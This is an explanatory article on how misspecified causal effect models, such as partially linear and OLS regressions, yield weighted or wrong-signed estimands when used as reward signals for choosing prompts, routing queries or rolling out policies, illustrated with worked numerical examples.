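# What misspecified effect models estimate when they are used as reward signals

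## What is an effect model, and why use one as a reward?

An effect model is a fitted model of how much an action changes an outcome in a given context. The action may be a drug, a discount, a training programme or, in recent work on language models, the wording of a prompt. Statisticians and econometricians have long built such models to decide, for example, which patients a doctor should refer for risky surgery or which customers should receive an offer. More recently, engineers have begun to use the estimated effect as a reward signal, the number that a training run or a search is designed to maximize.

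People use an effect model as a reward mainly because, once fitted to old records, it can score thousands of candidate actions without anyone having to try them. The risk is that a search will pick the action with the highest score even if that score is high because of an error in the model. When the model's form is wrong, some of these errors remain however much data the modeller collects.

### Choosing a prompt for a query

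Suppose a company answers math questions by sending each one to a language model with either a plain prompt or a detailed one that includes worked examples. *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of prompt as a problem of cause and effect. The context $X$ is what the company knows about the question before it picks a prompt. The action $D$ is the prompt, 0 for plain and 1 for detailed. The outcome $Y$ is the answer's score, here 1 if correct and 0 if not.

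Each query has two potential outcomes: $Y(0)$, the score it would get with the plain prompt, and $Y(1)$, the score it would get with the detailed one. A log of past traffic normally holds just one of them. The idea goes back to Jerzy Neyman in 1923 and Donald Rubin in 1974. Since the other outcome is missing, the usual object of study is an average over queries that share a context, the conditional effect (in the literature, the conditional average treatment effect or CATE):

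$$\tau(x) = E[\,Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = x\,].$$

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns an action to each context. Its policy value, $V(\pi) = E[Y(\pi(X))]$, is the average outcome if the policy chose the actions. *Efficient Policy Learning* (Athey and Wager, 2017) measures value relative to a policy of never taking the action, which subtracts a constant and leaves $E[\pi(X)\tau(X)]$. This is the average conditional effect over all contexts, counting zero where the policy doesn't act. With no budget or other constraint, the best policy therefore uses the detailed prompt wherever $\tau(x)$ is positive.

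Regret is the gap in policy value between the best available policy and the one chosen. Athey and Wager measure it against the best policy in a permitted class, such as rules simple enough for emergency medical staff to apply in the field. A policy can therefore have zero regret and still achieve less than an unconstrained rule would.

Some invented figures will help:

| Query type | Share of queries | Correct with plain prompt | Correct with detailed prompt | How often the log has the detailed prompt |
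|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 80% | 90% | 20% |
| Hard | 50% | 30% | 40% | 80% |

The last column is the propensity, the probability that the action was taken in that context when the data were collected. The logging policy is the rule that determined these probabilities. In this example, staff tended to choose the detailed prompt when a question looked hard. The detailed prompt adds 10 percentage points on every kind of query. Always using it has a value of 65%, compared with 55% for always using the plain prompt.

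### Why a raw outcome predictor can mislead an optimizer

Using the predicted score under each prompt as the reward, which is the obvious choice, can lead an optimizer to pick the wrong prompt. In the log above, answers to the detailed prompt are correct 50% of the time ($0.2 \times 90 + 0.8 \times 40$) and answers to the plain prompt 70% of the time. An optimizer that maximizes the predicted score picks the plain prompt for every query and loses 10 points. Chen and colleagues describe the same problem, in which prompts tried mostly on easy queries look better than they are. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives the parallel case of a router, a program that decides which language model answers each query. If the router sends the harder queries to the larger model, the larger model looks worse in the logs.

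That predictor did not account for query difficulty. A perfect predictor of the score from both context and prompt would show the 10-point gain among both easy and hard queries, and the prompt with the highest predicted score would be the right one. Subtracting a baseline would not change the choice. If $\mu(x,t)$ is the expected score of prompt $t$ on query $x$, and $t_0$ is some standard prompt, then the effect of $t$ relative to the standard is $\mu(x,t) - \mu(x,t_0)$. The second term is the same for every candidate $t$, so whichever prompt maximizes the difference also maximizes $\mu(x,t)$. Chen and colleagues point this out, and add that they prefer the effect mainly because it is easier to interpret.

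The case for an effect model therefore has to rest on the errors that a fitted predictor makes in practice, not on effects being a better thing to maximize. *Bayesian Regression Tree Models for Causal Inference* (Hahn, Murray and Carvalho, 2017) explains where these errors come from. When the score depends mostly on difficulty and only a little on the prompt, many functions fit the data about equally well but imply quite different effects. Flexible predictors need regularization, a penalty that favours simple functions, and the choice among these functions then depends on the penalty, for reasons unrelated to the prompt. If the penalty shrinks the estimated influence of difficulty, and the prompt is correlated with difficulty, the prompt's coefficient will include part of difficulty's influence.

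Hahn and colleagues derive the resulting bias exactly for a linear model. It is close to zero when the actions were assigned at random. Otherwise it depends on unknown coefficients, so the analyst cannot control it, and it can be extreme even when the data include every confounder (a factor that influences both the action and the outcome) and the model has the correct form. The bias is easiest to reproduce when people choose the action based on how they expect the case to turn out without it, as the staff did in the prompt example and as physicians do when they treat the patients with the worst outlook.

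In *Causal LLM Routing*, Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025) tested how much worse a router performs when it ignores how models were assigned to queries. They trained routers on a benchmark of 44,241 queries and 13 language models, revealing only one model's result per query. With cost given no weight, a router that ignored assignment scored 66.88. One that fitted a separate outcome model for each language model scored 83.34, and a router trained on every model's result scored 85.99. The gap between the first two is large, but the logs were simulated, and the simulation picked models partly by their actual accuracy on the query, which a router cannot fully infer from the query itself. The second router also still predicted outcomes, only more carefully. The experiment is therefore evidence for taking assignment into account, but much weaker evidence for any particular way of doing so. The data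 of Chen and colleagues do not settle the matter either, because they ran each of 185 math queries with each of 201 prompts, so no prompt had the benefit of easier queries.

### The partially linear model

The standard effect model separates the two influences by construction:

$$Y = \theta D + g(X) + \varepsilon, \qquad E[\varepsilon \mid X, D] = 0.$$

Here $g(X)$ is the baseline, how well a query of this kind does with the plain prompt, and it can be any function. $\theta$ is the effect of the action. The model is called "partially linear" because only the action has to enter linearly. Peter Robinson showed in 1988 how to estimate $\theta$ without choosing a formula for $g$. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues showed how to do this with machine learning predictions in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (2016, usually cited by its 2018 journal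 date).

Everything from here on assumes no unmeasured confounding, meaning that among queries with the same recorded context, the choice of prompt was as good as random. It also assumes overlap, meaning that each prompt had some chance of selection in every context. The first assumption is strong for logs, because staff may have reacted to something that the log does not record. For routing, Frauen and colleagues list as an open question whether the prompt and the logged context are enough to satisfy it. If this assumption fails, none of the steps below corrects the estimate.

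The procedure then runs as follows.

1. Split the data at random into several parts, or folds.
2. For each fold, use the other folds to train two predictors: one of the outcome from the context, $m(X) = E[Y \mid X]$, and one of the action from the context, $e(X) = E[D \mid X]$. For a yes-or-no action, $e(X)$ is the propensity.
3. In the fold left out, subtract the predictions. This gives the residuals $\tilde Y = Y - m(X)$ and $\tilde D = D - e(X)$.
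4. Pool the folds and regress residual on residual:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i \tilde D_i \tilde Y_i}{\sum_i \tilde D_i^2}.$$

Step 3 is residualizing, and a line of algebra shows why it works. Averaging the model over everything except the context gives $m(X) = \theta e(X) + g(X)$. Subtract this from the model and the baseline drops out:

$$Y - m(X) = \theta\,(D - e(X)) + \varepsilon.$$

In the example, the average score in the log is 0.82 on easy queries and 0.38 on hard ones. An easy query with the detailed prompt has an action residual of $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$ and an average outcome residual of $0.90 - 0.82 = 0.08$. A hard query with the plain prompt has residuals of $-0.8$ and $-0.08$. The residuals are $(-0.2, -0.02)$ for an easy query with the plain prompt and $(0.2, 0.02)$ for a hard query with the detailed prompt. All four points lie on a line with slope 0.10, which is the true effect,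 whereas the raw comparison gave $-0.20$.

Training each predictor on the other folds is called cross-fitting. It matters because a flexible predictor partly memorizes its training data, so its errors on those cases are tied to their own outcomes. Chernozhukov and colleagues construct a predictor that is nearly as accurate as theory allows but includes a small part of each case's own outcome. In their example, splitting the sample removes a bias in the estimated effect that would otherwise grow without limit relative to the sampling noise.

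### What orthogonality protects against

In practice, $m$ and $e$ must be estimated. An orthogonal estimator is built so that small errors in those estimates barely affect the estimated effect. The residual-on-residual regression is an example.

A naive alternative to the orthogonal residual method estimates the baseline $g$, subtracts it from the outcome and regresses the remainder on the raw action. If the estimated baseline is 0.05 too high throughout, the naive estimate in the example falls by the same amount, from 0.10 to 0.05. If both predictions in the residual method are 0.05 too high, its estimate is about 0.114. Halving all these prediction errors reduces the naive estimate's error to 0.025 and the residual estimate's error to less than 0.004.

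The reason is visible in the formula. Let $a(X)$ be the error in the outcome prediction and $b(X)$ the error in the action prediction. With plenty of data,

$$\hat\theta - \theta \;\approx\; \frac{E[ab] - \theta E[b^2]}{E[(D-e(X))^2] + E[b^2]}.$$

Every term in the numerator is a product of two errors, so modest errors have little effect. This protection depends on how quickly the errors shrink as data accumulates. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual benchmark, which is that prediction errors should shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$ in the number of cases $n$. The paper notes that no known method achieves this for a high-dimensional function without some simplifying structure. Text is high-dimensional, and in the paper's application with text data, the estimated effect can change substantially with the choice of learning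 algorithm.

### Where the protection stops

Orthogonality guards against errors in the two predictions, but not against a wrong form for the effect itself. The derivation above assumes, without checking, that $\theta D$ is a fair description of what the action does. Ahrens and colleagues make the related point that the method is useful only once the analyst has defined the target.

The estimand is the quantity an estimator converges to with unlimited data, whether or not it is the quantity wanted. In the example, the estimand of the raw comparison is $-0.20$ and that of the residual regression is $0.10$. A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the truth. Its estimate still converges to an estimand as the data grow, often with a reassuringly narrow margin of error.

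If we change the example so that the detailed prompt hurts on easy queries, from 80% to 70%, and helps on hard ones, from 30% to 50%, the conditional effects become $-0.10$ and $+0.20$, and no single $\theta$ can equal both. Even with the exact $m$ and $e$ and unlimited data, the procedure returns $0.05$. A policy that maximizes this reward uses the detailed prompt for every query and has a value of 60%. The best policy uses it only on hard queries and has a value of 65%, so the regret is 5 points, none of it due to prediction error.

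The estimate also depends on the logging policy. If staff had used the detailed prompt on half of the hard queries instead of 80%, with the same prompts and queries, the same procedure would return about $0.083$, because the regression gives more weight to contexts where both prompts had a good chance of being used.

*Estimating Representative Causal Effects with Double Machine Learning* (Lal and Chou, 2025) shows that, even with the true predictions, the coefficient from the residual regression does not in general equal the average effect when effects differ between cases or when the outcome is not linear in the amount of the action. The paper also notes that ranking actions by this coefficient is not the same as ranking them by their average effects. This is a problem for an optimizer, which uses the coefficient only to rank actions.

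Systems that search over actions usually use a more flexible formula than a single $\theta$. Chen and colleagues let the effect vary with the query. *CausalMix* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which chooses the mixture of training data for a language model, lets the effect vary with the state of the data pool. Both still assume that the effect is linear in a numerical description of the action, so the model could not represent a prompt feature that helps up to a point and then hurts, however good the two predictions are.

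## What does a single estimated effect average over?

If the true effect differs between contexts and the model allows only one effect, the residual regression returns a weighted average of the conditional effects. The weights come from the logging policy and can differ greatly from the share of cases in each context. The estimate can therefore be positive for an action that does more harm than good overall.

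### Deriving the weights

Keep everything from the residual regression except the assumption of a single effect, with a yes-or-no action and exact predictions $m$ and $e$. Write $\mu_0(X)$ for the expected outcome without the action. Then

$$E[Y \mid X, D] = \mu_0(X) + D\,\tau(X).$$

Averaging over the action within each context gives $m(X) = \mu_0(X) + e(X)\tau(X)$. Subtracting this removes the baseline, as it did before:

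$$E[\,Y - m(X) \mid X, D\,] = (D - e(X))\,\tau(X).$$

The only change is that the slope now depends on the context. With unlimited data, the regression of residual on residual converges to

$$\theta^* = \frac{E[(D-e(X))(Y-m(X))]}{E[(D-e(X))^2]} = \frac{E[(D-e(X))^2\,\tau(X)]}{E[(D-e(X))^2]}.$$

Within a context, the average of $(D-e(X))^2$ is the variance of the action there, so

$$\theta^* = \frac{E[\mathrm{Var}(D \mid X)\,\tau(X)]}{E[\mathrm{Var}(D \mid X)]}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(D \mid X) = e(X)(1-e(X)).$$

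These are the overlap weights. The variance peaks at 0.25 where the propensity is 50%, falls to 0.09 at 10% or 90%, and is zero where everyone or no one received the action. Joshua Angrist published the formula in 1998, in a study of voluntary military service and the labour market. His formula is for ordinary least squares (OLS), the standard way to fit a linear formula. *Quantifying the Internal Validity of Weighted Estimands* (Poirier and Słoczyński, 2024) restates his result that OLS gives exactly these weights if the propensity is linear in the context variables. It adds that the coefficient equals the unweighted average effect only if the variance of the action and the conditional effect are uncorrelated.

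This explains why the estimate changed with the logging policy for the prompt that hurt on easy queries and helped on hard ones. Propensities of 20% and 80% have the same variance, 0.16, so the first estimate was the plain average. A propensity of 50% on hard queries raised the variance there to 0.25 and moved the estimate towards the gain on those queries.

Machine learning predictions do not remove the weights. In *On doubly robust inference for double machine learning* (Dukes, Vansteelandt and Whitney, 2022), the orthogonal estimator for the partially linear model converges to the same overlap-weighted effect when the one-effect assumption fails. This holds if the estimated propensities converge to the true ones, even if the outcome predictions are wrong.

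When the propensity model is wrong, the OLS estimate is no longer an average of effects, because the level of the outcome also enters it. *Demystifying and avoiding the OLS "weighting problem"* (Hazlett and Shinkre, 2024) derives what OLS returns in this case. If the linear model overstates the propensity in some context by $a(x)$, that context's contribution to the numerator falls by $a(x)$ times the average outcome there. In one of the paper's simulations, the overlap formula implies an estimate of about 2.3, but OLS gives about 2.0. Subtracting an accurate outcome prediction first, as the residual method does, removes this extra term. The error then only enlarges the denominator, which pulls the estimate towards zero.

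### A positive estimate for a harmful rollout

Suppose the log covers two groups:

| Group | Share of cases | Propensity | Variance of the action | Effect | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0.50 | 0.25 | +1 | 57% |
| B | 80% | 0.05 | 0.0475 | −0.5 | 43% |

The regression converges to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.25 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.0475 \times (-0.5)}{0.2 \times 0.25 + 0.8 \times 0.0475} = \frac{0.031}{0.088} \approx +0.352,$$

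while the average effect is $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times (-0.5) = -0.2$. A decision maker who sees +0.352 and gives the action to everyone lowers the average outcome by 0.2 compared with giving it to no one. The comparison with existing practice is worse still. The logging policy reached half of group A and few people in group B, which was worth +0.08, so the rollout loses 0.28. The best policy gives the action to group A only and is worth +0.2.

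None of this comes from sampling error, and every weight is positive. Positive weights guarantee only that the estimate lies between the smallest and largest conditional effects, so it would have the right sign if the action helped everyone or harmed everyone. Here the effects have different signs, and the sign of the estimate depends on the logging policy. With the same groups and effects, the estimate is positive when the propensity in group B is below about 15% and negative when it is somewhat above that.

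Regression favours contexts where either action was likely because, for a given number of cases, they allow a more precise estimate of the effect. Suppose a log contains 1,000 cases. Group A has 100 cases with the action and 100 without, while group B has 40 with and 760 without. If outcomes are equally noisy everywhere, the precision of a comparison between $n_1$ cases with the action and $n_0$ without is proportional to $n_1 n_0/(n_1+n_0)$. That gives 50 for group A and 38 for group B, or 57% and 43% of the total, which are exactly the regression's weights. Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2016), in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, point out this equivalence for a regression with a separate baseline for each context. If both groups shared one effect, no other weighting would estimate it more precisely. The one-effect model assumes that they do, so it weights each group by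 how precisely the log can estimate its effect rather than by how many people the result would affect.

### Effects on the treated and the untreated

Słoczyński (2020), in *Interpreting OLS Estimands When Treatment Effects Are Heterogeneous*, splits the same coefficient another way, by who received the action. Let $\rho$ be the share of cases that did (the treated), and let $p(X)$ be the best linear prediction of the action from the context. $V_1$ and $V_0$ are the variances of $p(X)$ among the treated and the untreated. Then

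$$\theta_{\mathrm{OLS}} = w_1\,\tau_{\mathrm{treated}} + (1-w_1)\,\tau_{\mathrm{untreated}}, \qquad w_1 = \frac{(1-\rho)V_0}{\rho V_1 + (1-\rho)V_0}.$$

The average effect puts weight $\rho$ on the treated. OLS nearly reverses the weights, because its weight on the treated shrinks as their share grows. If $V_1 = V_0$, the reversal is exact and $w_1 = 1-\rho$. The two components can be read as causal effects only if there is no unmeasured confounding and the expected outcomes with and without the action are each linear in $p(X)$, which is a strong condition.

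The two-group example meets this condition. In that example, 14% of cases received the action. The average effect is +0.57 among those cases, because most belong to group A, and −0.33 among the rest. OLS puts 76% of its weight on the average effect among the cases that received the action.

This happens because least squares minimizes the error in predicting the outcomes in the log. When few cases had the action, nearly all of those outcomes occurred without it, so the fitted baseline mostly describes untreated cases. The coefficient then compares the treated cases with what the baseline predicts for cases like them, which is the effect on the treated. The average effect also requires predicting how the many untreated cases would have done with the action, but getting that right barely improves the fit to the log.

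Słoczyński's main application is the National Supported Work programme, an American job-training scheme. In a randomized experiment, the programme raised participants' 1978 earnings by an estimated $1,794. Economists have since used the programme to test whether regression can reproduce that figure when people from a national survey replace the experiment's control group. In the resulting sample of 16,177 people, 1.1% took part in the training. OLS with the fullest set of controls gives an estimated effect of $794. Słoczyński decomposes this estimate into an effect of $928 for participants, with a weight of 98.3%, and an effect of −$6,840 for everyone else, with a weight of 1.7%. The average effect over the whole sample is −$6,751.

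So the regression estimates the programme's effect on the disadvantaged people who joined it tolerably well, but is very poor at estimating the effect it would have on the whole sample. The −$6,840 figure is itself somewhat doubtful, because participants and survey respondents had little in common and the linearity condition appears to fail for the respondents in most specifications. But Słoczyński's alternative estimates for the respondents are also large and negative, so the sign looks more reliable than the size.

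When most cases received the action, OLS instead gives more weight to the effect on those that did not. In records of cash transfers to poor mothers in the United States before the Second World War, 87.5% of the sample were children of accepted applicants. An OLS regression using ages at death from death certificates estimates that a transfer lengthened the children's lives by about 1.7%. It puts 78% of its weight on the children of rejected applicants, for whom the estimated effect was larger. The estimated effect averaged over all the children is about 1.0%.

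By Słoczyński's rule of thumb, OLS should be close to the average effect when the treated and untreated groups are similar in size, but in many applications their sizes are far apart. Across 37 regression estimates from evaluations of labour-market programmes, the treated made up 17.7% of cases on average. At that share, the rule predicts that OLS will typically differ from the average effect by about 65% of the difference between the effects on the treated and the untreated.

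### Whose average effect is it?

The estimate of +0.352 is a correct average effect for some subpopulation. Poirier and Słoczyński ask when a weighted average can be read as the average effect in a subpopulation, and how large that subpopulation can be. They allow any subpopulation that an administrator could select using the recorded context and a random draw. They exclude subpopulations defined by potential outcomes, such as "everyone who benefits", because nobody can observe who belongs to them.

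Their answer is that such a subpopulation exists for every possible pattern of effects if and only if no weight is negative. To build the largest one, keep each case with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight. Its share of the population is then

$$\frac{\text{average weight}}{\text{largest weight}}.$$

In the example this is $0.088/0.25$, or 35.2% (the resemblance to the estimate is a coincidence). This 35.2% consists of all of group A and a random 19% of group B. It cannot be larger, because it already includes everyone in group A, and adding more of group B would change the mix. The regression has correctly estimated the average effect of a rollout that no one proposed, to all of group A and about one in five of group B.

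This share depends only on the contexts and the propensities, so an analyst can compute it before looking at outcomes. If some contexts have a propensity of 50%, a cruder upper bound on the share is $4\rho(1-\rho)$, which requires only the fraction $\rho$ of cases that received the action. For an action that 10% of cases received, the OLS estimate can represent at most 36% of the population.

Poirier and Słoczyński also use the share to set limits on the average effect. Suppose every individual effect lies between −1 and +1, as with a yes-or-no outcome. The 35.2% of cases have an average effect of 0.352, and the others could have any average from −1 to +1. The overall average effect then lies between −0.52 and +0.77, so it could be negative even though the estimate is positive. With an estimate of 0.352, the share would have to be above 74% to guarantee a positive average effect. These limits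 use only the estimate and the share, and the full data would narrow them.

### Bias to remove, or a target to defend?

Hazlett and Shinkre think statisticians have spent too much effort interpreting these weights, which in their view only describe how far a wrong model has moved the coefficient from the average effect. They recommend fitting a better model instead. They propose fitting one regression to the cases with the action and another to the cases without it, predicting both outcomes for every case, and averaging the differences, so that each case counts once. In the two-group example, this gives −0.2.

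Hazlett and Shinkre test the proposal on simulated data with seven equally common contexts. The effects range from −9 to +9 and average zero, and the propensity is 10% in the three contexts where the action harms and 50% in the others. Over repeated samples of 1,000 cases, OLS is too high by 2.02 on average, while the two-regression method is off by 0.005. The two-regression estimates vary only about 5% more from sample to sample, and their typical total error is little more than half as large. Hazlett and Shinkre acknowledge that these conditions suit their method, and that an analyst with many context variables and few cases, or with propensities that hardly vary, might prefer OLS and adopt its weighted average as the target. Their method also assumes that each outcome is linear in the context, and it is biased too in a simulation where that assumption fails.

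Li and colleagues defend the overlap-weighted effect as worth estimating for its own sake. They doubt that the plain average should be the default. That average describes switching every case from one action to the other, which is seldom a real option in medicine, and it covers whoever happens to be in the data, which may not be a natural population. The overlap population consists of cases that could well have received either action. In medicine, these are often patients whose treatment doctors disagree about (equipoise), and Li and colleagues argue that research on such patients may be the most needed.

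They also argue for overlap weights on grounds of precision, proving that when outcomes are equally noisy everywhere, these weights give the smallest large-sample variance of any choice of target population. Weighting for the plain average usually means dividing each case by the probability of the action it received, which produces enormous weights where that probability is small. In a comparison of medical spending between White and Asian Americans, this method gave one of the 1,446 Asian respondents almost a third of that group's total weight. In a study of 5,735 critically ill patients, overlap weighting put the effect of a heart catheter on 30-day survival at −6.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.3. Weighting for the plain average gave −5.9, with a standard error of 2.5. Both estimates indicate that the procedure did harm, so in this case the more precise method led to the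 same broad conclusion.

This defence remains current. *What is Overlap Weighting, How Has it Evolved, and When to Use* (2026) describes the method as increasingly common in clinical studies, especially those that try to imitate a randomized trial with existing records. The main complaint, made in *A Unified Framework for Causal Estimand Selection* (2024), is practical: it can be hard to say exactly whom the overlap population contains. A population defined by a fitted function of a hundred variables is harder to describe than "all of group A and 19% of group B".

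Both sides accept the same formula but disagree about whether the analyst chose the target or got it by default. Li and colleagues choose theirs openly, then weight the data to match. Someone who fits a one-effect model and passes the coefficient to an optimizer usually hasn't chosen a target, so the old logging policy determines it. In that situation, Hazlett and Shinkre's description seems more accurate.

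### What the number can decide

An all-or-nothing rollout should be judged by the average effect over everyone who would receive the action. The overlap-weighted effect is the wrong input however precise it is, and its precision can make it more misleading. Suppose a log has 1,000 cases, and outcomes vary around their expected values with a standard deviation of 1. The regression gives +0.352 with a standard error of about 0.11, while the plain average is −0.2 with a standard error of about 0.13. The regression estimate looks conclusive, even though it is the wrong one to use, and the plain average could be mistaken for noise. The same log gives clear estimates for each group separately, +1 for A and −0.5 for B, with standard errors of 0.14 and 0.16. Reporting both effects easily solves the problem when there are two groups, but with many contexts the separate estimates get noisier, and a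 model of how the effect varies can also have the wrong form.

The overlap-weighted effect is exactly the right quantity for deciding whether to make an action slightly more likely by multiplying its odds in every context by the same factor, just above 1. The propensity in each context then rises in proportion to $e(X)(1-e(X))$, so the change in policy value is proportional to $E[e(X)(1-e(X))\tau(X)]$, the numerator of the regression's estimand. The change improves the policy if and only if the estimate is positive. This gives some support to Li and colleagues' suggestion that the overlap population contains the cases most responsive to a shift in policy. In the example, raising the odds by 10% in both groups moves the propensities to 52.4% and 5.5% and improves the average outcome by about 0.003.

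The guarantee covers only small changes. In the example, policy value rises until the odds of receiving the action are about two and a half times their original level, when 71% of group A and 12% of group B receive it. Raising the odds further in both groups lowers policy value. A manager who relaxes a rule a little may never reach that point, but an optimizer that gives the action to everyone whenever the reward is positive will exceed it.

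Lal and Chou's warning about rankings applies here too, because each action's estimate depends on its own log. Suppose a second action improves the outcome by 0.2 in every context, so its estimate is +0.2 under any logging policy. An optimizer that ranks the two actions by estimated effect picks the first, at +0.352. If everyone then receives the first action, the average outcome is 0.4 lower than if everyone had received the second.

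## When do some groups count negatively, and how often does it matter?

Overlap weights are variances, so they cannot be negative, but they arise only when the model of the action is right. If that model has the wrong form, some groups can get negative weights, and a benefit to those groups then lowers the estimated effect. As a result, an action that helps some people and harms nobody can get a negative estimate.

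Economists have studied negative weighting for several years, mainly in evaluations of policies that different places adopted at different times. Hull (2026) checked a large body of published work in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?* and found that negative weighting rarely produces a confident conclusion with the wrong sign. This is less reassuring when an optimizer uses the estimate as a reward, because maximizing it can mean choosing actions that harm the negatively weighted groups.

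### A line that predicts 110%

Suppose a log contains equal numbers of easy, medium and hard queries, with difficulty coded 0, 1 and 2. Staff used the detailed prompt on 5% of easy queries and on 95% of medium and hard ones. With the plain prompt, answers score 8, 7 and 6 on a ten-point scale. The detailed prompt adds one point on hard queries and has no effect on the others, so its average effect is a third of a point.

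An analyst regresses the score on the prompt and on difficulty, entered as a single number. This is equivalent to predicting the action with a straight line $p(X)$ and using the residual, $D - p(X)$. The action rates in the three groups are 5%, 95% and 95%, and the best-fitting line predicts 20%, 65% and 110%. The residual averages zero over the whole log, but −0.15, +0.30 and −0.15 within the three groups.

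To see what this does to the weights, compare the line with the true propensity $e(X)$. Least squares leaves errors $e(X) - p(X)$ that are uncorrelated with every linear function of difficulty. Since the expected score with the plain prompt, $\mu_0(X)$, is linear here, it drops out of the estimate. What remains comes from the queries that had the detailed prompt, which make up a share $e(X)$ of each group and have an action residual of $1 - p(X)$. With unlimited data, the coefficient is therefore

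$$\theta^* = \frac{E[\,e(X)(1-p(X))\,\tau(X)\,]}{E[\,e(X)(1-p(X))\,]}.$$

If $p(X) = e(X)$, these are the overlap weights again. If the line exceeds 1 in some group, that group's weight is negative.

| Difficulty | Propensity | Linear prediction | $e(1-p)$ | Weight | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (0) | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.0400 | 16/111 | 0 |
| Medium (1) | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.3325 | 133/111 | 0 |
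| Hard (2) | 0.95 | 1.10 | −0.0950 | −38/111 | +1 |

The estimate is −38/111, or about −0.34. An optimizer with this reward would stop using the detailed prompt, which would lower the average score by about 0.32 compared with what staff were already doing.

In the log, the average score falls by a full point between easy and medium queries, while use of the detailed prompt rises from 5% to 95%. Between medium and hard queries, the score falls by only 0.05 and use of the prompt stays the same. No single slope for difficulty fits both steps. The least-squares slope is about −0.37 per step, which is too shallow for the step from easy to medium, and a negative coefficient on the prompt accounts for part of the remaining drop.

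The whole error comes from the straight line. Propensities of 5% and 95% have the same variance, so a correct model of the action would weight the three groups equally and give +0.33, the true average. Replacing the difficulty score with a separate indicator for each level would remove the error.

### Which of the two models has to be right?

In *Dynamic Causal Effects in a Nonlinear World*, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2025) analyse regressions that macroeconomists use to estimate the effects of policy surprises. Their results also apply to the prompt example. If the action had the same effect on every case, a correct model of either the action or the outcome without the action would be enough. The example correctly models the outcome without the action, since scores with the plain prompt fall in a straight line. The regression would therefore have returned exactly 1 if the detailed prompt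 had added one point everywhere.

When effects vary, a correct model of the action guarantees that no weight is negative, even if the baseline model is wrong. If only the baseline model is correct, the estimate is still a weighted average of true effects, but some weights may be negative. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller therefore recommend checking the form of the control variables as well as which ones are included, for instance by testing whether squares and interactions improve the prediction of the action.

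A correct baseline is easy to confuse with a correct outcome prediction in the residual method, which also includes the effect of whatever action was usual in the context. In the example, the baseline is a straight line but the average logged scores (8, 7 and 6.95) are not. Habibnia, Maasoumi and Shah (2026), in *Double Machine Learning for Panel Data*, derive a formula that keeps the two apart, for a study that compares changes in two groups of American banks. The same algebra applies here. With $a(X)$ and $b(X)$ again the errors in the outcome and action predictions, the residual regression converges to

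$$\frac{E[\mathrm{Var}(D \mid X)\,\tau(X)] + E[a(X)\,b(X)]}{E[\mathrm{Var}(D \mid X)] + E[b(X)^2]}.$$

When straight lines predict both the action and the outcome, the example gives $(0.0158 - 0.0475)/(0.0475 + 0.045)$, which is −0.34 again. If the analyst keeps the straight line for the action but predicts the outcome exactly, the product of errors disappears and the estimate is +0.17, which has the right sign but is about half the right answer.

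The formula matters for machine learning because a method that keeps every predicted propensity between 0 and 1 can still produce a wrong sign if its two errors are large and related. Orthogonality does not prevent this, because it protects only against small prediction errors. The analyst also cannot measure the problem from the action model's prediction error. In the example, the average squared error is 0.0925, of which 0.0475 is unavoidable chance and 0.045 comes from the wrong line. As Habibnia and colleagues point out, the analyst cannot work out this split from the total.

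### What nonnegative weights guarantee

When the weights are never negative and add up to one, the estimand has the correct sign if the action helps every group or harms every group. It can still have the wrong sign if the action helps some groups and harms others, as the harmful rollout showed. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller note that Blandhol, Bonney, Mogstad and Torgovitsky (2022) call estimands with such weights "weakly causal".

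With a negative weight, even that limited guarantee is gone, since some pattern of entirely positive effects will produce a negative estimate.

### Adoption at different dates

Most of the debate about negative weights concerns two-way fixed effects, a regression for data that follow the same units over several periods. The regression includes a constant for each unit, a constant for each period, and an indicator for whether the unit has received the action yet. Analysts usually justify it by assuming parallel trends, which means that without the action, all units' outcomes would have risen and fallen together.

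Suppose branch A of a firm adopts a scheduling tool in month 2, branch B adopts it in month 3, and both keep it. The tool raises a branch's output by 1 in the first month of use and by 4 in the second, as staff learn how it works. Nothing else changes.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of A, relative to no tool | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Output of B, relative to no tool | 0 | 0 | 1 |
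| Predicted action for A | 1/6 | 2/3 | 7/6 |
| Predicted action for B | −1/6 | 1/3 | 5/6 |

The regression predicts the action as the sum of a branch term and a month term. For branch A in month 3, the prediction exceeds 1, as it did for hard queries. The three branch-months with the tool get weights of 1 (A in month 2), −1/2 (A in month 3) and 1/2 (B in month 3). The estimate is $1 - 2 + 0.5 = -0.5$, although the tool raised output in all three branch-months, by an average of 2.

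Averaging two simple comparisons gives the same number, −0.5. From month 1 to month 2, A gained 1 and B, which had no tool yet, gained nothing, so A's gain minus B's is +1. From month 2 to month 3, B gained 1 on adopting the tool, but A gained 3 because its staff were still improving, so B's gain minus A's is −2. The second comparison uses A as the control even though A already has the tool, so it subtracts A's growing benefit from B's gain.

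In a 2021 paper, Andrew Goodman-Bacon traced the problem to comparisons of this kind. Clément de Chaisemartin and Xavier D'Haultfœuille had shown in 2020 that the coefficient is a weighted average of effects in which some weights can be negative.

A more flexible model of the action does not solve the problem here. The log contains each branch-month only once, and the branch either had the tool or did not. Habibnia and colleagues show that a flexible function of a unit's average exposure and the date can reproduce its adoption history exactly. The residual action is then zero everywhere, which leaves no variation from which to estimate an effect. Two-way fixed effects must therefore rely on a correct outcome model, and Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller find that weights can be negative in that case.

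### Reasons to worry less

Kirill Borusyak and Peter Hull replied in 2024 that negative weights are no concern when the action was as good as randomly assigned and the regression reflects that design. Hull later described the negative weights as "ex post", meaning that they describe the one assignment that happened. Averaging over all the assignments that could have happened gives "ex ante" weights, which are never negative.

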